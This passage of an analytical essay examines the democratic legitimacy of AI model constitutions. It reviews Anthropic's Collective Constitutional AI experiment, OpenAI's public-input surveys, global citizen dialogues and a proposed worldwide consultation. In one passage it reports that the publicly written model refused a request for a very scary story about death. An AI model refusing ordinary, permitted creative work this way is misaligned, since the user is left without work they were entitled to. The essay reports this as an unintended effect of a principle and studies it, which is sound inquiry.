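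War is the most serious case. Abiri cites press reports that the American military used Claude to help identify targets in its strikes on Iran in March 2026. People who lived near those targets had far more at stake than any subscriber, but they had no subscription to cancel. Even a worldwide vote on Claude's constitution might not have helped them. Anthropic wrote it for its general-access models and told *Time* magazine that it would not necessarily train models for the military on the same text. Abiri concludes that the constitution does not govern the military models at all, which goes further than the company's statement. Still, he is right that a public can ratify only the rules a company submits to it, and private contracts may govern some of the most dangerous uses.

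Companies can also change their rules quickly. OpenAI can correct a mistake without the approval of three quarters of the states, which an amendment to the US Constitution requires, so its users are unlikely to be stuck with a bad clause for two centuries. But a company can remove a good clause just as quickly. Abiri notes that OpenAI's chief executive had called advertising a last resort before the company announced personalized advertisements in January 2026. A public that ratified a model constitution would gain little protection if the company could amend it the next day.

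### Affected people or experts

Perhaps no public should ratify the rules, and a company could instead consult experts in ethics, law and AI, as Anthropic did when it sought comments on its constitution. Steingrüber and Baum call this approach epistocratic and compare it with a democratic one, in which the people affected choose an AI system's values.

Reasonable people disagree about values, and about whether moral questions have correct answers at all, so no expert can justify imposing a rule by proving it correct. Supporters of the democratic approach hope that giving everyone affected a say can justify the rules instead.

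They may also expect better rules. People often know their own interests better than experts do, and large groups can be more accurate than their members. A theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet shows that if each voter has a 60 per cent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, a majority vote among three people is right about 65 per cent of the time, and among 101 people about 98 per cent. But if each voter has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, which is one of the things in doubt here, and that voters judge independently, which they would not do if many of them asked the same chatbot how to vote. Steingrüber and Baum add that the theorem could also apply to a large panel of experts.

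They find more promise in an argument about coercion, which depends on four claims:

1. A company can coerce people through the rules it gives an AI system.
2. This coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic procedure could justify it.
4. Experts could neither prevent it nor justify it.

Steingrüber and Baum doubt all four to some degree. Suppose an AI assistant refuses to buy meat for its owner. If he can easily buy it himself or use another assistant, the company has not coerced him, any more than a vegan supermarket coerces its customers. But if everyone has to shop through that one assistant, the company has coerced him. Steingrüber and Baum suggest ensuring that people can always choose among several AI systems with different values, which would remove much of the coercion without a vote.

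This remedy works for users. But Steingrüber and Baum describe the democratic approach as one that could include everyone affected, directly or indirectly, and their coercion argument concerns only the people who use the system. A choice of several models helps an employer who screens applications, but it doesn't help the applicants. It also doesn't help the victim of an attack planned with a more permissive model, and more variety could make things worse in that case.

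Someone who is very unsure about morality also needs a reason to be sure that coercion is unjustified. Steingrüber and Baum allow that people may be more certain about coercion than about other moral questions, which seems a good enough answer. But some coercion is plainly justified. On Barnett's account, a model may refuse, without a terrorist's consent, to help him make a pathogen, because he has no right to make one.

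A democratic procedure faces the boundary problem again, because its designers have to assume things such as equal votes or free discussion, which some of the people affected may reject. People may also agree on very little. A worldwide public could probably agree that a model should not help a murderer, but would be much less likely to agree on what the model should tell a teenager about abortion. The company would then have to settle the disputed questions itself, which the vote was supposed to avoid.

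Experts have methods for making decisions when they are unsure about values. One is to give each moral view a probability, multiply it by how good or bad an action would be under that view, and add the results. For the assistant that can buy meat, suppose the experts think there is a 70 per cent chance that buying it is harmless and mildly useful, worth 10 points, and a 30 per cent chance that it is a serious wrong, worth minus 40. If refusing scores zero, buying scores 7 minus 12, or minus 5, so the assistant should refuse. The experts would then be imposing a rule based on a view they consider probably false. A customer who disagreed could question who chose the numbers, since the method does not establish who should choose them.

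Steingrüber and Baum conclude that the best approach may combine expert judgment and public participation with safeguards against AI monopolies and against models that all have the same values. They leave open how to divide the work between experts and the public, which depends largely on the kind of rule. Biologists know better than the public which laboratory instructions would help someone make a dangerous pathogen, but they have no similar advantage in deciding how much useful medical information everyone else should give up to make an attack less likely. People who will never use the model have as much at stake in that decision as its users, and perhaps more if they live somewhere with few doctors.

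## Whom AI companies and researchers have asked so far

Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked members of the public how AI models should behave, but neither has put its model constitution to a public vote. Meta, Google DeepMind and several research groups have also held public consultations, many with about 1,000 people. The organizers of each consultation set its franchise by deciding who could take part, and they also decided what would happen to the answers.

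### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization working on public participation in technology, asked 1,002 American adults to help write a constitution for a chatbot. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Collective Constitutional AI* that a survey company recruited the participants to match the adult population by age, gender, income and region. The company's tools did not allow a match by race.

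The organizers also tested for knowledge by requiring participants to have read news about generative AI in the previous four months and discussed it with friends or family in the previous month. Pilot runs without this filter had attracted too many spam answers. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not distort the sample much, because 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But many of those people had probably not both read about AI and discussed it recently. A job applicant who did not know that software had rejected her could easily have failed the test.

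Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and could then add their own. The organizers supplied the first 21. They later removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything that a constitution could not achieve, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity, which left 275 statements. Participants cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each, so most people voted on only a small part of the list.

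The organizers selected statements that had high agreement across two opinion groups. Software formed the groups by sorting participants according to how they had voted, with roughly two thirds in one group and one third in the other. For each statement, the organizers multiplied the share of the first group that agreed by the share of the second. A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to enter the constitution, which required about 85 per cent of each group to agree if support was equal. A statement with 95 per cent agreement in the larger group but only 60 per cent in the smaller one would score 0.57 and fail, even though 83 per cent of all participants supported it.

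The organizers often dropped statements that a majority supported, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this process a kind of majority rule. The news site Democracy Technologies reports that 56 per cent of participants wanted the AI to prioritize the needs of marginalized communities and 25 per cent did not. A statement about correcting historical injustices had 58 per cent in favor and 27 per cent against. The organizers dropped both. They also dropped a statement that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare.

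This rule protected the smaller group, much as the requirement for a majority of cantons protects small cantons in Switzerland. But the threshold had no democratic basis. The organizers chose it so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's, which made the two easier to compare. Agreement on the surviving statements may also have been shallower than it looked. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that everyone seems to want truthfulness but that people differ on what makes something true. A principle requiring a model to be truthful can therefore win almost everyone's vote without settling which sources the model should trust.

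Staff then merged similar statements and reworded them into 75 principles, written as instructions to the model. Participants could vote against individual statements they saw, but they never voted on the finished text, so they could not reject the constitution as a whole.

Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. One constitution was written from the public's statements, and the other was Anthropic's standard text. The models scored almost the same on general knowledge (72.3 and 72.4 per cent) and school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2 per cent). People who compared their answers found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The public's model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a bias test, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. Only the public's constitution included an instruction to make answers accessible to disabled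 people.

These results are encouraging, but they come from a single comparison and concern the quality of the text, not anyone's right to impose it. Oddly, the public's model gave answers to political survey questions that were slightly less like those of Americans across the political spectrum, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion.

Some principles had effects that their supporters may not have expected. One was to choose the response that was "least scary". When asked for a very scary story about death, the public's model refused, while the standard model wrote one. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they could have shown participants examples of how models behave before the vote.

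The instructions had told participants that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab", but Anthropic had agreed only to train an experimental model, which it did not offer to the public. It later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its 2024 Claude 3 models. Huang and colleagues avoid claiming that their participants expressed the will of the American public.

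### OpenAI's grants and its 2025 survey

OpenAI began in 2023 with a program called Democratic Inputs to AI, which funded ten teams, selected from nearly 1,000 applicants, to build prototypes for gathering public opinion on AI. According to OpenAI, the teams had trouble recruiting people with little access to technology and combining many viewpoints into one coherent result. The company then formed a team called Collective Alignment to work on using public input in training. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who advised the program, complains in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026) that it never came close to what a company with OpenAI's reach could have supported.

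In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project asked another 1,000 Americans what would make AI safe for the public. Participants wrote statements and ranked one another's. The Project's *AI Risk Prioritization* describes OpenAI as a "committed audience", meaning it would consider the results and respond. Participants strongly favored regulation and ranked the danger of too much regulation last. OpenAI responded with a general promise to keep exploring public input but, as Democracy Technologies notes, named no specific steps.

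The Collective Alignment team's own survey came closer to the company's actual rules. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English, which alone excluded most of the world's adults, though they could explain their choices in their native language.

Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts, which OpenAI had picked because people might reasonably disagree about them. OpenAI then had a model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, which the participants did not review. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time, and OpenAI announced that they "largely agree with the Spec".

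The survey does not quite support that conclusion. The participants agreed with one model's interpretation of a document that nobody had shown them. OpenAI also admits that the model was trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec.

Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI's researchers turned these disagreements into proposed changes, partly with a model's help, and the proposals then went through internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the project, reproduces some of the outcomes.

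| Proposal | Decision |
|---|---|
| Say clearly that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whatever politician, party or campaign it concerns | Adopted |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted, because of the risk of political targeting on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred until OpenAI had better safeguards |

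The adopted change clarified a rule OpenAI already had. The other two had considerable support among participants, and OpenAI overruled them. It may have been right to, because a person who judges one tailored political message at a time cannot see what would happen if a campaign sent out ten million of them. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues more generally that a legitimate process can still produce bad norms. But the decisions also show that the participants were advisers. OpenAI did not check the final wording with them, and it said it was least likely to adopt changes to the most authoritative rules in the Spec.

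In January 2026 OpenAI published more of what the participants had written. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) collected about 15,000 criteria for good answers to 986 prompts. To test the criteria, the researchers brought back 685 of the original participants and recruited 297 new ones from 31 countries. People preferred the answer the criteria favored a little more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

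Hitzig and colleagues published a full list of criteria and a shorter one that leaves out conflicting items. On a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted the answer to explain the Islamic context and another wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The short list includes neither request. The researchers warn that the short list often reflects the dominant views in their pool of participants, and they do not claim to represent what all people want from AI.

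### Consultations across many countries

The Collective Intelligence Project has tried to reach a wider public through its Global Dialogues, a series of online discussions about AI. The project's *2024 Annual Report* describes a pilot in which 1,200 people in 68 countries answered forty questions in eight languages. The report puts the cost of a worldwide citizens' assembly at more than $10 million, and the pilot cost between a tenth and a hundredth as much as traditional methods. The project held six more dialogues in 2025, with over 10,000 participants from more than 70 countries.

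*Democracy and AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project's review of 2025, calls the dialogues the world's most representative evidence of what people want from AI. That may be true, since the other evidence is weak. But the participants come from Prolific, a company that pays people to take part in online studies, so people who had never signed up for such work could not take part. Sessions last between 15 minutes and an hour, according to the organization's *Global Dialogues* page. Each country's sample is also small. Ten thousand people across six dialogues and 70 countries average about two dozen per country in each dialogue.

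People who do paid tasks online may be more comfortable with AI than their neighbors are, which matters for findings such as the 58 per cent who agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their local elected representatives. The Collective Intelligence Project reports that Meta, the AI company Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes have used its results, mainly to decide what to test models for, but none of them had to follow those results.

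Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recorded what people from many countries thought of their conversations with AI models, but only the British and American samples matched the census. Landemore describes several consultations by Anthropic and Meta.

| Consultation | People | Countries | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's forum on cyberbullying, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 | 32 | Discussed harassment in virtual reality in small online groups |
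| Meta's two forums on generative AI, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 each | Several | Discussed how chatbots should treat users and their data |
| PRISM, by Kirk and colleagues, 2024 | 1,500 | 75 | Judged answers in 8,011 conversations with 21 models |
| Anthropic's interviews, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 | 159 | Told an AI interviewer, in 70 languages, how they used AI and what they hoped for |

Anthropic's interviews were by far the largest consultation, but only people who already used Claude could take part. The interviews were not connected to any proposed text, and Anthropic did not ask its users to approve the constitution it published in January 2026.

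Participants can also express only the preferences that the organizers' options allow. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes a project that collected 233,319 comparisons of AI answers from people in five countries. The project found that models' usual answers are too alike to reveal the main ways people's values differ. If all four answers to a question about caring for elderly parents assume that adult children should put their own careers first, someone who disagrees can only choose the least bad. The project therefore prompted models to write more varied answers.

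*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a research survey covering attempts at community control of AI, concludes that the big companies have clearly explored such methods but do not seem to have adopted them in any meaningful way. OpenAI's revised rule on political content and Anthropic's principle on disability are small exceptions.

### Samples and electorates

These consultations used samples of people. Researchers choose a sample to resemble a larger group, and its answers can be good evidence of what that group thinks. But a ratifying electorate can stop a proposed text from becoming law by voting no.

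A sample can include people whom an election leaves out. In the invented community, 140 of the 500 adults could vote on the constitution. A panel of 50 drawn by lot from all 500 would have included, on average, 36 people who could not vote: 20 free women, 10 enslaved people and 6 free men without a freehold. If this panel had opposed the constitution by 30 to 20, its answer would have been much better evidence of what the community wanted than the voters' 34 to 22 approval.

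But the other 450 adults would not have chosen the panel and could not have removed it. If the panel had approved the constitution, they would not have authorized it, even if most of them agreed with it. In 1788, voters had at least elected the delegates to the ratifying conventions.

People can authorize a panel beforehand, as they do when their legislature passes a law on juries, or they can keep the final decision for themselves. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens recommended legalizing abortion, but abortion became legal only after the voters, as the ratifying electorate, changed the constitution in a referendum the next year.

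The AI consultations also fell short of a lottery, since organizers usually took volunteers from an online panel and filled quotas for age, sex and region. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) proposes using stricter quotas and random selection to choose the people whose judgments shape a model's training. It acknowledges that a demographic match does not amount to democratic legitimacy, because two women of the same age and education can want opposite things.

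Panels nevertheless have advantages over elections. One voter among a billion has almost no chance of affecting the result and little reason to study a long constitution. A member of a 1,000-person panel has much more influence, and the organizers can pay her for her time, explain the subject and let her question experts. Most consultations so far have made little use of these advantages. Democracy Technologies points out that the early ones fell short of the usual standards for citizens' assemblies, partly because they took place entirely online and it was unclear what effect they would have.

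Divya Siddarth, who co-founded the Collective Intelligence Project, answers that her group could have spent ten years designing a perfect process but chose to show what was possible. She hopes companies will eventually have to consult the public. This is a good defense of the experiments, since in 2023 company staff would otherwise have written the rules without public input. It would do little to defend a company that cited such an experiment as the public's consent.

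None of these consultations was a ratification, because no group of participants could stop a company from using a text. The closest to a choice between whole constitutions was an academic survey in *Beyond Preferences* (2026), which showed 51 people two AI constitutions written by algorithms and asked which they would prefer for governing AI in the United States. No company had promised to act on the result.

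A company could have its draft ratified without holding a worldwide election. It could draw 1,000 people by lot, give them a month to study the draft, and promise not to train a model on it unless 600 approved. The panel could reject the text, so its approval would be a ratification, though by an extremely small electorate. Someone outside the company would have to enforce the promise, or the company could ignore an inconvenient result.

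### A worldwide consultation through AI platforms

Landemore's essay, which appeared in the magazine *Noema*, proposes something much larger. She wants AI companies to ask people everywhere what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. The plan has three stages:

1. AI models interview people through products such as ChatGPT and combine the answers into a draft constitution for AI within months.
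2. People discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems moderating, and correct it.
3. Citizens' assemblies meet around the world, with referendums where possible, and a final global assembly can "ratify, amend or supersede" the earlier texts.

Landemore chose the platforms because they can reach many people quickly. She cites more than a billion monthly users for ChatGPT, more than 900 million for Google's Gemini and about a billion for Meta AI. Many people use more than one, so the three together reach at most about 2.9 billion people, or 35 per cent of the world's population. The consultation would leave out at least 65 per cent, though that figure includes small children.

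The people outside would also differ from the users, since they include people without internet access and people who avoid AI because they object to it. An illustrator who refuses to use ChatGPT because she thinks it was built on stolen drawings has a view on what AI should never do, but to express it she would have to open an account with the company she is avoiding. The property tests of 1788 gave the vote to people with a stake in land, and a vote held through the product would similarly favor people who find it useful.

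Landemore concedes that the first draft would have "limited legitimacy" because the participants might not represent humanity. She argues that today's accepted constitutional traditions began with exclusions at least as serious, since men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion instead of voiding the documents. The history is accurate, but it is a weak reason to accept a new exclusion, because Black and female Americans waited generations for the correction.

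Landemore's plan has a better answer in its third stage, when the final assembly could replace the whole draft. But she says that this stage would go ahead "as time allows", and if it never did, the users' draft would be the only one. Even the final assembly's approval would not be ratification in the strict sense, because the result would not be law. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners invoke but no court can enforce.

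AI models would heavily influence the first draft, because they would summarize what hundreds of millions of people said. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites evidence that AI summaries consistently underrepresent minority views and change with the order in which the models read the contributions. Landemore cites an *Economist* comparison of 25 leading models with surveys from 88 countries, in which some models were more secular or more individualist than any of those countries. She suggests publishing the results by region so that a global average does not hide disagreements. This would show differences between India and France, for example, but would not help a minority that is outnumbered in every region.

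*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, November 2026) gives some idea of how people would feel about each stage. In the experiment, 746 people helped to divide a budget among AI safety priorities in three ways. In the first, a single AI model interviewed the person and wrote the policy, much as in Landemore's first stage. In the second, an AI agent interviewed the person and then argued on her behalf in a discussion with other agents. In the third, she joined the discussion herself, with four AI agents. Most people preferred to take part themselves, and they liked the single model least. Sending an agent closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between using the single model and taking part themselves, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness.

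Agents might not represent everyone equally, however. In 5,947 simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues found that an agent had more influence on the result if it was instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative, or if it spoke later. Agents running on Claude had more influence than those running on four other companies' models. In such a consultation, a person who knew how to instruct her agent, or who had a better model, would in effect have more than one vote.

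The companies would also be asking the public about their own products. They would control the accounts, the interviewing models and probably the wording of the questions. Landemore wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly so that the companies do not own the result. A second essay, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), calls for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign is trying to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation part of international AI governance.

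The organizers could fix some of the first stage's exclusions fairly easily. AI companies could drop the requirement to have an account, as New York dropped its property test in 1788, and pay local organizations to interview people by telephone or in person, in languages the models handle badly. Interviews would be slower and more expensive than a message inside an app, but the illustrator could then object to ChatGPT without using it.
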